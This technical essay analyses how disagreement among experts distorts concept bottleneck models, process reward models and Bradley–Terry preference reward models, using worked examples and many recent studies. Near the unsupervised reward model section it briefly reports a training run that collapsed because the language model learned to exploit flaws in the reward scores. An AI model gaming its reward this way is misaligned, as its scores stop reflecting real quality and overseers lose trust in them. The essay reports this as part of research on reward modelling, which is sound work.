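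Another approach is to ask for a correction only when it is likely to help. For each concept, Pugnana's model either predicts a value or defers to a person, and training penalises it according to this rule:

- if it predicts, the cost is 1 for a wrong value and 0 for a right one
- if it defers, the cost is λ, plus 1 if the person is wrong

This λ is the penalty for asking the expert, unlike the λ in the earlier loss. If the model has a 25% chance of error and the expert a 20% chance, the model should ask when λ is 0.02, because 0.20 + 0.02 is less than 0.25, but not when λ is 0.10. Pugnana and colleagues tested the idea partly with simulated people who were right 60%, 80% or 100% of the time.

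The rule clearly improves on treating everyone as infallible, but it still measures error against the recorded label. Like the Dawid and Skene model, it therefore counts an expert who defines a concept differently as inaccurate, and it would learn not to consult that expert. It also assigns one expert to each concept, so it cannot represent disagreement between two.

### Intervals for uncertain concepts

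A probability of 0.6 for a concept can mean that the model has seen too few similar cases, or that people would disagree about this one. Several probabilistic concept models try to describe the uncertainty more fully. Penaloza and colleagues explain that ProbCBM adds a hidden variable whose spread represents uncertainty, while stochastic concept bottleneck models also learn which concepts occur together, making corrections more efficient. Neither model's uncertainty necessarily reflects expert disagreement. In tests of a rival method, Penaloza's team covered parts of the photograph, and ProbCBM's uncertainty hardly changed.

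CREDENCE, which Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) describe in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, uses separate parts of the model for the two kinds of uncertainty. It works on text in four steps:

1. Five small predictors each estimate the probability of every concept.
2. The lowest and highest estimates form an interval for the concept.
3. The variance among the five estimates measures reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty.
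4. A separate output, trained on annotators' labels, predicts irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty.

The intervals also show how far the answer could move. The lowest possible score combines the lower end of each concept with a positive weight and the upper end of each concept with a negative weight. The highest score does the opposite. Take two concepts with weights 2 and −1, intervals of 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.3, and b = 0:

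lowest score = 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.5

highest score = 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.4

For a yes-or-no answer, these scores correspond to probabilities of 62% and 80%. The answer is "yes" across this range, so the uncertainty about the concepts doesn't change it. If b were −1, the score would run from −0.5 to 0.4, and the answer could be "yes" or "no".

These intervals describe disagreement among predictors, not among experts. All five predictors learn from the same labels, so they may all give 0.9 to a sentence that human readers disagree about. The extremes may also combine estimates from different predictors, so the range of answers can extend beyond what any single predictor would give.

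CREDENCE handles each case according to which of the two uncertainty measures are high, meaning above the median. The accuracies below are for a collection of restaurant reviews.

| Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatoric uncertainty | Response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Automate | 78.8% |
| High | Low | Collect more training data | 56.6% |
| Low | High | Send to a person | 85.7% |
| High | High | Decline to answer | 65.3% |

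The model is more accurate on the cases it sends to people than on those it handles alone. That can make sense if reviewers are there to make judgement calls, but it is a poor use of them if they are there to catch errors. Because the cutoff is the median, about half of all cases count as ambiguous, however clear the texts are.

The main evidence for the aleatoric measure is its correlation of 0.785 with ambiguity in the restaurant reviews, compared with 0.356 for the best comparison method. Mukherjee and colleagues measured ambiguity by how often annotators chose "unknown" for food, service, ambiance or noise. They describe this as disagreement, but if a review never mentions noise and every annotator chooses "unknown", the annotators agree completely. They lack information that the reviewer could supply, so the uncertainty isn't irreducible either.

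The comparison also favours CREDENCE, because its aleatoric output is trained on the same kind of signal the test uses. Without that output, its correlation fell to 0.356, level with the best comparison method. The result shows that a model can learn to predict "unknown" labels for new reviews, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the model has a better way of discovering ambiguity. On datasets about emotions and hate speech, the highest correlations were about 0.20 and 0.46.

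The paper also reports that correcting the five concepts with the most aleatoric uncertainty raised accuracy on the reviews by 18.7 points, compared with 6.4 for the five with the most epistemic uncertainty. This is hard to interpret because the review data have only four concepts, so correcting five would mean correcting all of them under either measure.

### When two experts enter opposite corrections

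Under the standard rule, a second correction replaces the first. If one dermatologist changes "atypical network" to present and a colleague changes it to absent, the model's advice depends on whose correction came last. A better system would keep both entries, with the experts' names and reasons, and calculate the model's advice under each.

Suppose the model's score for a biopsy is 2 × network + 3 × streaks − 1.5, and it recommends a biopsy when the probability is above 50%.

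| Predicted chance of streaks | Biopsy if network present | Biopsy if network absent | Biopsy if network entered as 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 96% | 77% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 23% | 45% |

When streaks are clearly present, the model advises a biopsy whichever dermatologist is right, and it can record the dispute for whoever maintains the training data. Without clear streaks, the advice depends on which dermatologist is right. Averaging their corrections would give 45%, and the model would advise waiting, which would hide that one expert's reading leads to a biopsy.

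If the experts disagree about several concepts, the model should be run separately with each expert's complete set of corrections. With the weights of 2 and −1 from the interval example, if one expert marks both concepts present and the other marks both absent, the scores are 1 and 0. Interval arithmetic would give a range from −1 to 2, because it includes combinations that neither expert believes. A stochastic model needs particular care because it may change related concepts in response to a disputed correction.

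When the experts' answers differ, the system should prompt them for the reason before anyone has to choose an answer. The experts can often fix a slip or a poor image themselves. If they define the concept differently, the model should use the definition behind its training labels, because the head's weights were fitted to that definition. The correction screen should therefore show that definition. A developer who wants to keep both definitions can make them separate concepts, but then has to collect labels for each and retrain the head.

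The system should also ask the experts what they would do. If both want a biopsy, as in the invented case from the first section, the biopsy should go ahead even when one expert's correction makes the model advise waiting. If they still disagree about the biopsy, the model should show both answers to the doctor responsible for the patient and let that doctor decide.

This procedure follows from how the models calculate their answers, but it is untested, because none of these studies had two people correct the same case in opposite directions. The choice of what to store can also affect other patients, because developers can use corrections as new training labels, as Penaloza's team did in one experiment. If a system stores only the last entry, it will gradually learn the standards of whoever usually makes that entry.

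## Process reward models when the steps are disputed

An expert can dispute one concept in a skin image and accept all the others, but the steps of an argument depend on one another, so an objection to one step can change what an expert thinks of every later step. To train a process reward model, a developer has to turn these judgements into a score for each step, and then into a score for the whole solution.

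The model reads a problem and its solution up to step t, and gives that step a score rₜ between 0 and 1. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, give the usual training objective, in which yₜ is 1 if the recorded label is "correct" and 0 if it is "incorrect":

loss = −Σ [yₜ ln(rₜ) + (1 − yₜ) ln(1 − rₜ)]

This is the soft-label log loss summed over the steps, so if 90% of labellers accept a step, training pushes its score towards 0.90.

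Developers usually compare whole solutions by the product of their step scores or by the lowest score. The product treats each score as a probability and penalises longer solutions. Ten steps that each score 0.97 have a product of 0.74, while twenty have a product of 0.54. The minimum doesn't penalise length, but it reflects only objections to the weakest step.

### Ten experts and ten steps

Suppose ten experts judge a ten-step solution. Nine accept every step and one rejects every step. Each step then has 90% support, so the minimum step score is 0.90. The product of the step scores is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, although nine of the ten experts accept the whole solution.

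Now suppose each expert rejects exactly one step, and no two reject the same one. Each step still has 90% support, so the minimum and the product are the same as before, but this time no expert accepts the whole solution.

Support for individual steps therefore doesn't determine how many experts accept every step. That share is at most the support for the least-supported step, and at least 1 minus the sum of the shares who reject each step. Here, that range is 0% to 90%. Taking the minimum support across steps gives the correct share when all the objections come from the same people. If objections are independent, for example because every expert accidentally marks 10% of steps wrong, the correct share is the product of the support for each step.

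Majority labels hide even more, because the majority accepts every step in both cases. A model trained on them would learn to score every step near 1, even in the case where every expert sees a mistake in some step.

The two cases also call for different checks. An expert who rejects every step may have mixed up the rating buttons, or may reject a premise the whole solution depends on. The overseer can find out which by asking the expert one question. If ten experts each reject a different step, the overseer has to check all ten objections, since each may be a slip or a real flaw that the other nine experts missed.

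### Valid, useful or promising

Experts may also disagree because they are answering different questions. One may ask whether a step is valid (it is true and follows from what came before), another whether it is useful (it brings the solution closer), and another whether it is promising (someone who continues from it will probably reach the right answer).

In the school fraction problem, the solver reaches 5x = 2(3x − 7). Doubling both sides would be valid but useless, and a good solver would still find that x = 14. Writing 5x = 6x − 7 would be invalid because the 7 must also be doubled. But a solver who checks the work may notice the error and recover, so this step can also be promising.

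PRM800K's labels combine the first two meanings, since a step counts as negative if it is incorrect or unreasonable. Lightman and colleagues tested four ways of scoring solutions, taking either the product or the minimum of the step scores and counting neutral steps as either correct or incorrect. The share of chosen solutions with the right answer ranged only from 77.4% to 78.2%, a difference of four problems out of 500. The treatment of ambiguous steps hardly affected how often the right answer was found, but it could matter a great deal to someone who reads the step scores.

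Song, Su and colleagues (2025) show in *PRMBENCH* how much can depend on the definition of an error. They had GPT-4o insert faults, including redundant steps and circular reasoning, into correct solutions from PRM800K. A redundant step does not make a solution wrong, but the benchmark counts it as an error. People scored 84.8 out of 100 on false statements and 80.2 on redundancy, while one of the best process reward models scored 73.7 and 50.4. Part of the gap on redundancy may come from differing definitions, because the model's developers had trained it to find wrong steps, not unnecessary ones.

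Some developers instead reward progress, which is the change in a solver's chance of reaching the right answer. If that chance is 60% before a step and 90% afterwards, the step's progress is 0.3. A valid restatement of the problem scores about zero. Unless the instructions say which of these properties to judge, a developer can't tell an expert who found a step false from one who merely found it unnecessary.

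### After the first error

Once a solution contains a mistake, even the validity of later steps becomes unclear. If the solver mistakenly writes 5x = 6x − 7 and then x = 7, the second line follows from the first but is false. One annotator could mark it correct and another incorrect, both with good reason. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls the correctness of such steps "ill-defined".

The usual remedy is to label only up to the first error, as the PRM800K labellers mostly did. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* gets the same result by labelling the solution so far instead of the single step. A partial solution either contains an error or doesn't, and once it does, every longer version does too. The model's task is then to find the first error, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* gives the corresponding formula:

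probability that the first error is at step j = r₁ × r₂ × … × rⱼ₋₁ × (1 − rⱼ)

Lightman and colleagues adopted the convention of stopping at the first error to keep labelling costs down and to compare fairly with outcome supervision. The convention also makes it valid to multiply step scores when experts disagree. If each expert stops at their first objection, a step's score estimates the share of experts who accept it among those who accepted every earlier step. Multiplying these shares gives the share of all the experts who accept the whole solution.

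In the first ten-expert case, the dissenter rejects step 1 and doesn't vote on later steps. Step 1 gets nine votes out of ten and every later step gets nine out of nine, so the product of these shares is 0.90. In the second case, the votes are nine out of ten, then eight out of nine, and so on down to none out of one, so the product is 0.

| Pattern of objections | Experts who accept the whole solution | Product if experts label every step | Product if experts stop at their first objection |
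|---|---|---|---|
| One expert rejects every step | 90% | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Independent slips on 10% of steps | 35% on average | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Each expert rejects a different step | 0% | 0.35 | 0 |

This works only if the developer trains on the experts' individual labels, not on a majority vote. It also makes single-step scores harder to interpret, because strict experts drop out early and the later scores reflect the views of the more lenient ones. In the first case, steps 2 to 10 score 1.00, although one expert would have rejected them all.

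Stopping early also discards information that doctors may need. A second mistake rarely matters in a failed algebra solution, but in a treatment plan it may be a wrong dose. Zheng and colleagues label every step in *MedPRMBench* because clinical errors can spread and occur together. Their altered chains have 9.6 steps on average, of which 3.3 are wrong, and the first error comes at about step 3. If the physicians had stopped there, about two-thirds of the steps would have no label.

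Under this convention, experts also have to agree on where the first error is, which is hard. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied AI solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult problems. They defined the first error as the earliest step that commits to a false claim. Trying an approach and abandoning it did not count, nor did leaving out a proof. In a pilot, six annotators scored 18 solutions. Pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% within one step. Exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement, and the team settled its rule for such steps during this pilot, so agreement might have been higher under the final rule.

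First-error labels can represent a dispute of this kind fairly well. Suppose one expert places the first error at step 4 and another at step 6. Step 4 then has one vote out of two for being correct, step 5 has one out of one, and step 6 has none out of one. The formula gives steps 4 and 6 each a 50% probability of being the first error, and the product of the three fractions is 0. The model can therefore learn that the solution is wrong and that experts disagree about where it first goes wrong.

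### PRM800K and what followed

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 on PRM800K as a process reward model and used it to choose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. It chose a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, more often than majority voting or an outcome model, which is trained only on final answers. On 234 newer exam problems, with 100 solutions to each, the process reward model was right 72.9% of the time, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

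The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team also compared smaller models trained on the same solutions, and those trained on step labels again did better. But the large reward model supplied the labels for this comparison, so they all followed one standard. The large model counted a step as incorrect if it gave "negative" a probability above 20%, so a step that a quarter of labellers would reject counted as wrong. The experiment is good evidence for step labels in general, but not for step labels from people who disagree.

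Later models soon beat the 2023 result. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a small open model reached 87.1% on the same kind of competition problem by majority vote over eight answers, without a reward model. When they trained a reward model on PRM800K and used it to pick one of eight answers, the pick was right 64.9% of the time across seven test sets, compared with 66.2% for the majority vote.

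Developers have also made great progress in mathematics and programming by rewarding only answers that a program can check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many important tasks have no such check. Step labels could be most valuable for these tasks, but they are also the tasks on which experts disagree most.

### Labels from continuations

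Because expert labels are expensive, many developers generate step labels automatically. The common method, Monte Carlo estimation, has three stages:

1. Give a language model the problem and the solution up to a certain step.
2. Have it finish the solution several times, often eight.
3. Compare the final answers with the recorded one.

The soft version labels the step with the share of continuations that reach the recorded answer. The hard version labels it correct if at least one does.

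The method doesn't ask experts to label steps, so it records no disagreement among them. It labels a step correct if at least one of eight model continuations from that step reaches the recorded answer, so the label can differ from whether the step is actually correct. If the model recovers from a wrong step in 20% of its continuations, the step has an 83% chance of being labeled correct. A correct step in a problem so hard that the model succeeds only 10% of the time has a 43% chance of being labeled wrong. A different model would produce different labels for the same steps.

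Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human labels on part of PRM800K, using seven language models in turn to write the continuations. The labels matched on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on the model. People had marked about 73% of the steps in the whole dataset as correct, so labeling every step correct might have agreed with the human labels more often, unless the test sample was more evenly balanced.

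Zhang and colleagues trained otherwise similar reward models on labels from three sources. They used ProcessBench to measure how well the models found errors. In this test, a model has to identify the first faulty step in a solution or indicate that there is none. The score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on sound ones.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Error-finding score | Right answers when choosing among eight |
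|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Human labels were best for finding errors but worst for choosing answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that models often reach right answers through faulty steps. A strict reward model gives such solutions low scores, which hurts its results on a test scored only by the final answer. The differences are small in the last column but not in the error-finding column.

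The contrast was even greater for solutions with a right answer but a faulty step, which are the main reason for judging steps. ProcessBench contains 521 of them. By the paper's figures, the model trained on PRM800K found the faulty step in about 33% of these, and a model trained on an open collection of continuation labels found it in about 4%.

Continuation scores also need a different rule for scoring whole solutions. If a solver would succeed 80% of the time from each of three steps, multiplying the scores gives 51%, although the chance of success is still 80%. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for models trained on continuation labels, while the product and the minimum suited models trained on human or judge labels.

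*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) describes a faster method that still depends on a recorded answer. It measures how much a step raises a language model's probability for the right answer compared with several wrong ones. This took 84% less time than continuations and gave slightly better labels, but it measures the step's influence on the model's answer, not whether the step is true.

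### Correcting the automatic labels

Zhang and colleagues corrected the labels by keeping a solution only if the continuations and a judge model placed the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. A reward model trained on this smaller set found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger filtered set, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and found the faulty step in about 56% of the 521 solutions with right answers.

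The filter removes disputed steps along with wrong labels, so the reward model learns mainly from clear cases. Agreement between the two methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both used models from the same family, which may make the same mistakes.

After filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones. This result doesn't count against soft labels from experts, because the soft labels tested were continuation scores, which measure how often one model succeeds when continuing from a step rather than how many experts accept the step.

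The noise-aware method that Xie and colleagues published in January 2026 corrects labels in two stages. First, a judge model checks each successful continuation and counts it as a failure for a step if it explicitly corrected that step. With the larger of two judge models, this raised agreement with human labels to between 67% and 71%. Second, the team trains a reward model, replaces any label that differs from the model's score by more than a set threshold, and trains again. The error-finding score rose from 30.4 with uncorrected labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second. When choosing among eight answers, the final model was right 75.9% of the time, almost the same as a majority vote at 75.8%.

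The second stage would be risky with expert labels. Suppose 90% of experts accept a kind of step and the model has learned to score it 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, the method would keep the "correct" labels and change every "incorrect" label from 0 to 0.90. The average label would then be 0.99, so one round would almost erase the disagreement of one expert in ten. Xie and colleagues assume that a large gap between label and score usually means the label is wrong. This is reasonable when the labels come from failed continuations, but not when they come from experts who apply a different standard.

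In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined where continuation labels go wrong. On problems the model seldom solves, it tends to fail even after correct steps, so the labels place the first error too early. On problems it usually solves, a capable model can repair mistakes for a while, so the labels place the error too late, often by only a step or two. SCAN therefore uses problems the model usually solves. It also gives soft labels, adjusted for the model's ability, to the last two steps before the apparent error. If the model normally solves a problem 80% of the time but only 40% of the time from a given step, the label is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

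It makes sense to allow for an error in a neighbouring step, because the physics annotators also agreed much better to within one step than on the exact step. A model trained on SCAN's 197,000 automatically labelled samples averaged 59.1 on ProcessBench, above the 56.5 for a model trained on the human labels in PRM800K. But the SCAN model raised far more false alarms on the hardest of the four problem sets. It found 38% of first errors and accepted 53% of sound solutions there, while the PRM800K model found 30% and accepted 86%. An overseer who used the SCAN model to decide which of these solutions to review would have to check almost half of the sound ones.

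*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* trains a reward model without step labels or final answers. A language model reads several solutions with possible error locations marked, and its probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" after each step show which locations it rates most plausible. The reward model learns to predict these locations. It scored about 48 on average at finding errors, compared with 37 when the same language model judged each solution separately. It chose among eight answers as well as a model trained on PRM800K's step labels.

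The unsupervised reward model also held up better when used to train other language models. One run with the supervised reward model collapsed within 50 rounds because the language model had learned to exploit flaws in the scores. The unsupervised version completed the same training, though it failed with a different language model. All of these experiments were in mathematics. The method removes the need for an answer key, but it teaches whatever standard the original language model happened to absorb.

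Human labels are still needed alongside automatic ones. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that a model trained on pseudo-labels was very poor at locating errors, and concluded that step annotations remain particularly important for this task.

Another kind of correction keeps the labels unchanged and estimates how reliable each score is. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a model that predicts a score and its standard deviation, then subtracts half the deviation from the score. A step with a score of 0.90 and a deviation of 0.10 gets an adjusted score of 0.85. This could help an overseer find doubtful steps, but one of the paper's tests ignored steps with neutral labels, where a measure of doubt would be most useful.

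### When the final answer is disputed too

Continuation labels depend on a recorded answer, which experts in medicine or law may dispute. Suppose the recorded answer for the skin lesion is "biopsy", but a competent minority would wait. A step such as "the lines are even, so the risk is low" makes continuations less likely to recommend a biopsy, so most will miss the recorded answer. The step will probably count as wrong, even if every dermatologist agrees that the lines are even.

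Answer keys can be unreliable even in physics. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. They also dropped questions with more than one defensible answer. The answer to one question about metal fatigue depended on whether the solver assumed one million or ten million load cycles, both standard choices.

A judge model that sees the answer key can repeat the key's errors. Yeadon and colleagues asked AI models to find errors in physics solutions, with and without the right answer. Seeing the right answer helped the models catch solutions with wrong answers, but the study found no evidence that it helped them find faulty reasoning behind right ones. The team then told seven of the models that false answers were known to be correct. When the false answer matched a faulty solution's conclusion, the models reported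 errors in that solution 66 percentage points less often. When it contradicted a sound solution, they reported errors 58 points more often, and 83% of the additional reports placed the error in a step of the reasoning. If a hospital's answer key reflected one side of a medical dispute, a judge model could therefore report nonexistent mistakes in the other side's reasoning.

Several methods for medicine have the same weakness. *C-MIG* (2026) sorts process rewards for diagnosis into three groups. The first rewards a step that contains the recorded diagnosis word for word, and the second rewards a step that makes that diagnosis more likely. The third uses a stronger model as a teacher, so it doesn't always need an answer key, but its quality depends on the teacher's competence.

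*FaithMed* (2026) judges steps by how they use evidence, applying criteria from evidence-based medicine that fit the kind of step. For example, it checks whether a search targets the right information or whether the model has appraised what it found. An overseer can apply such criteria without knowing the diagnosis. Doctors may still disagree about whether the evidence was good enough, but their disagreement will at least be about the step itself.

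Direct labels from physicians also remain usable. A reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on their medical chains identified the first error in 89% of cases. In matched tests, physicians' review of the training labels raised the share of errors found by 6.6 percentage points and cut false alarms on sound chains from 5.6% to 2.1%. The reward model still missed nearly half of the errors where a necessary earlier step was absent, and about a third of missing safety checks. Reward models trained on mathematics missed most clinical errors. These results concern errors deliberately inserted by language models, after the team had removed many disputed corrections, so they provide little evidence about steps that physicians dispute.

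In one of the inserted errors, a chain of reasoning includes a made-up blood test result, and later steps rely on it, but the final diagnosis is still correct. Experts can settle a step like this because anyone with the patient's record can check whether the test took place. They can also check dose calculations, quotations from a statute and filing deadlines. For these steps, a developer can reasonably insist on one correct label, whatever experts think of the conclusion.

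Some steps are matters of judgement, such as whether a symptom justifies a scan or whether a delay was legally reasonable. For these steps, the developer should record each expert's first objection and the reason for it. The overseer could then see, for example, that seven of ten physicians accept the whole argument, two first object to the choice of test at step 3, and one first objects to the dose at step 6. To catch later mistakes, the developer can ask the experts to continue as if the disputed step were right, and store those labels separately so that they don't distort the product of the step scores.

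## Reward models trained on divided preferences

To train a reward model, developers usually show annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The annotator marks no steps and gives no reasons, so a single vote has to carry everything she noticed and every standard she applied. The usual way to turn votes into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response one score, r, and assumes that the outcome of a comparison depends only on the gap between two scores:

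chance of a vote for A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to minimize log loss on the recorded votes. If 60% of experts choose A over B, the loss is lowest when A scores ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 higher than B. If 90% choose A, the best gap is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20.

A reward gap of 0.41 fits a panel in which every expert finds the two responses nearly equal and would choose A six times out of ten, but it fits equally well a panel in which 60% of the experts are certain that A is better and 40% are certain that it is worse. Experts on the first panel would be content with either response, while many on the second will be unhappy whichever response the developer's model learns to give.

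With three responses, giving each a single score can even reverse the majority's preference between two of them. In an invented example, a panel of experts compares three replies to a message from someone in distress. Reply A is warm and doesn't mention that an AI wrote it. Reply B is warm and includes a reminder that an AI wrote it, and reply C is cold and includes the same reminder. Sixty per cent of the experts dislike reminders and rank A over B over C. The other 40% insist on them, as one of the three psychiatrists did, and rank B over C over A.

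| Reply | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

Reply A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote. But if the developer collects equally many votes on each pair, the best-fitting scores are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. With these scores, the model predicts that 58% of experts prefer B to A, when only 40% do. No three scores could reproduce the votes, because the experts unanimously prefer B to C, which requires an enormous gap between those two scores. If A also scored above B, the model would predict an almost unanimous preference for A over C, rather than the actual 60%.

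### Which reply should win

The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks candidates by the sum of their pairwise win rates. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to evenly sampled pairs always ranks responses by this rule. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rates have the same total as its observed win rates, because otherwise changing its score would lower the loss. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by observed total.

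Siththaranjan and colleagues trace the problem to "hidden context", meaning anything that affects an expert's vote but is missing from the reward model's input. The expert's identity is one example, and the instructions she received or the day of the week could be others.

Careless votes do less damage to the ranking. If the experts clicked at random on 10% of pairs, the totals would be 1.36 for B, 1.18 for A and 0.46 for C, and the order would not change. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the scores rank responses by their average value to annotators if hidden context adds the same random variation to every response. This condition fails when experts have different standards, because they may disagree strongly about one response and hardly at all about another.

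Ranking B first may not be a mistake. Majority rule favours A, but 40% of the experts think A is the worst reply, and nobody thinks that of B. A developer could instead compare the average value that experts place on each reply, which depends on how strongly they prefer one reply to another. Suppose the majority gives A, B and C 10, 9 and 0 points, and the minority gives them 0, 10 and 5. B then beats A by an average of 9.4 to 6.0. If the majority gives 10, 1 and 0 and the minority gives 8, 10 and 9, A beats B by 9.2 to 4.6. The experts rank the replies the same way in both cases, so their votes would also be the same.

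Choosing among these rules is a choice of values. Majority rule lets 60% of experts overrule the rest, the Borda count favors replies that few people rank low, and averaging gives more influence to people with strong feelings. A developer who fits the usual model is choosing the Borda count, perhaps without knowing that there is a choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, while a few need that information badly. The chatbot omits the grant under the Borda count and mentions it under averaging. But the researchers also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

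The result also depends on which responses the developer sampled. A would come first if C made up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, even though no expert ranks C first. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) estimated how much different groups valued each answer to 1,519 opinion survey questions. They found that changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. These are calculations from survey data, not tests of trained reward models, but they suggest that the problem isn't confined to contrived examples.

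Annotators can also exploit the rule. If more than a third of A's supporters falsely voted for C over B, B's total would fall below 1.2 and A would win.

### What anonymous votes cannot reveal

Many datasets record how many annotators chose each response but not who they were. Nobody can then work out each annotator's preferences from the totals, as two invented panels show.

| | Half the experts | The other half | Votes on every pair |
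|---|---|---|---|
| Panel X | A over B over C | C over B over A | 50–50 |
| Panel Y | B over A over C | C over A over B | 50–50 |

No expert in Panel X ranks B first, but half of those in Panel Y do. Every vote count is the same for both panels, so collecting more votes would not tell them apart. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same vote shares.

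Average value is just as hard to recover. Shirali and colleagues prove this by imagining a group whose preferences become 100 times stronger while enough indifferent people join to make the group 1% of the population. The average value of every response stays the same, but 99% of the votes are now coin flips. A larger multiplier brings the votes arbitrarily close to an even split, whatever the original ranking was, so no fixed number of anonymous votes is enough to recover the ranking by average value.

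A small change to data collection would distinguish the two panels. In Panel X, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in Panel Y, everyone who prefers A to B prefers C to B. Linking two votes from each expert with an anonymous code would reveal this difference, and so would asking each expert to rank all three responses. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) call three-way preferences a necessity in the subtitle of *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of votes from the same person also allow an approximate correction towards average value, because they reveal how much preferences vary.

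If representatives of every type of user vote on every pair, there is an exact method that uses only the unanimous votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the ratio of the chance that everyone votes for A to the chance that everyone votes for B equals e raised to the sum of the voters' score gaps between A and B. Unanimous votes are therefore enough to determine the average gap. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every exact method that trains the language model directly on votes, without a separate reward model, must ignore all split votes.

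This method would be a poor way to use an expert panel because it relies on people who sometimes vote against their usual preference. Experts with settled views on AI reminders would never agree unanimously about A and B, so the method would learn nothing about that pair. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which requires knowing each person's type.

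### A mean and a spread for each response

A reward model can also output a mean score μ and a standard deviation s for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models of this kind with the formula

chance of a vote for A over B = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. A vote near 50–50 can now mean that two responses have similar means or that their spreads are large.

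The formula does not determine the scale, because doubling every mean and spread leaves its predictions unchanged. This ambiguity alone would not affect which response to a prompt scores best. But many datasets contain only one or two pairs of responses per prompt, so a single vote share may have to determine two means and two spreads.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) add two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, which record whether a response passes a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If a response has a 50% chance of passing the high bar, its mean reward is 1. If it also has an 84% chance of passing the low bar, that mean is one standard deviation above −1, so the standard deviation is 2. If its chance of passing the low bar were 98% instead, the mean would be the same but the standard deviation would be about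 1.

With a small language model trained on the MultiPref dataset, anchors raised accuracy on the RewardBench test. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 71.7%, the version with a spread but no anchors scored 73.2%, and the anchored versions scored between 78.4% and 82.1%. On PPE-P, a test based on people's votes, the ordinary model scored 59.3%, while at least two of the three anchored versions did worse, at 56.3% and 58.2%. With another dataset, HelpSteer3, anchors improved results on both tests.

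These gains are hard to attribute to better modeling of disagreement, because the anchors came from an existing reward model or from judge models, and the ordinary models in the comparison did not receive this extra information. Each anchor label was also a single judge's verdict, so the learned spread partly measures how hard that judge's verdicts were to predict. Experts could instead supply the anchors by marking whether each response is acceptable and whether it is good, which would give the spread a clearer meaning.

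### A full distribution of scores

The mean and spread of a set of ratings don't show whether experts split into two opposed camps or hold a broad range of opinions. If half the experts rate a response 0 and half rate it 4, the mean is 2, a rating that nobody gave. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset in which several people rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. They found that the ratings fell into separate clusters for 28% of the responses.

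Their model can represent such clusters. It starts from a random number and removes noise in ten steps, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and response, to produce a possible score. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which may form one cluster or several.

For helpfulness, the average Wasserstein distance between these scores and the human ratings was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the model was better by that measure (0.85 against 1.02) but slightly worse by two others. None of the baselines predicted a separate mean and spread for each response, so the test doesn't show that a model needs more flexibility than that.

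The clusters are also an unreliable sign of opposed camps. The model produced separate clusters for 63% of the responses that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point. An overseer who assumed that each cluster represented a school of thought among the experts would often be wrong.

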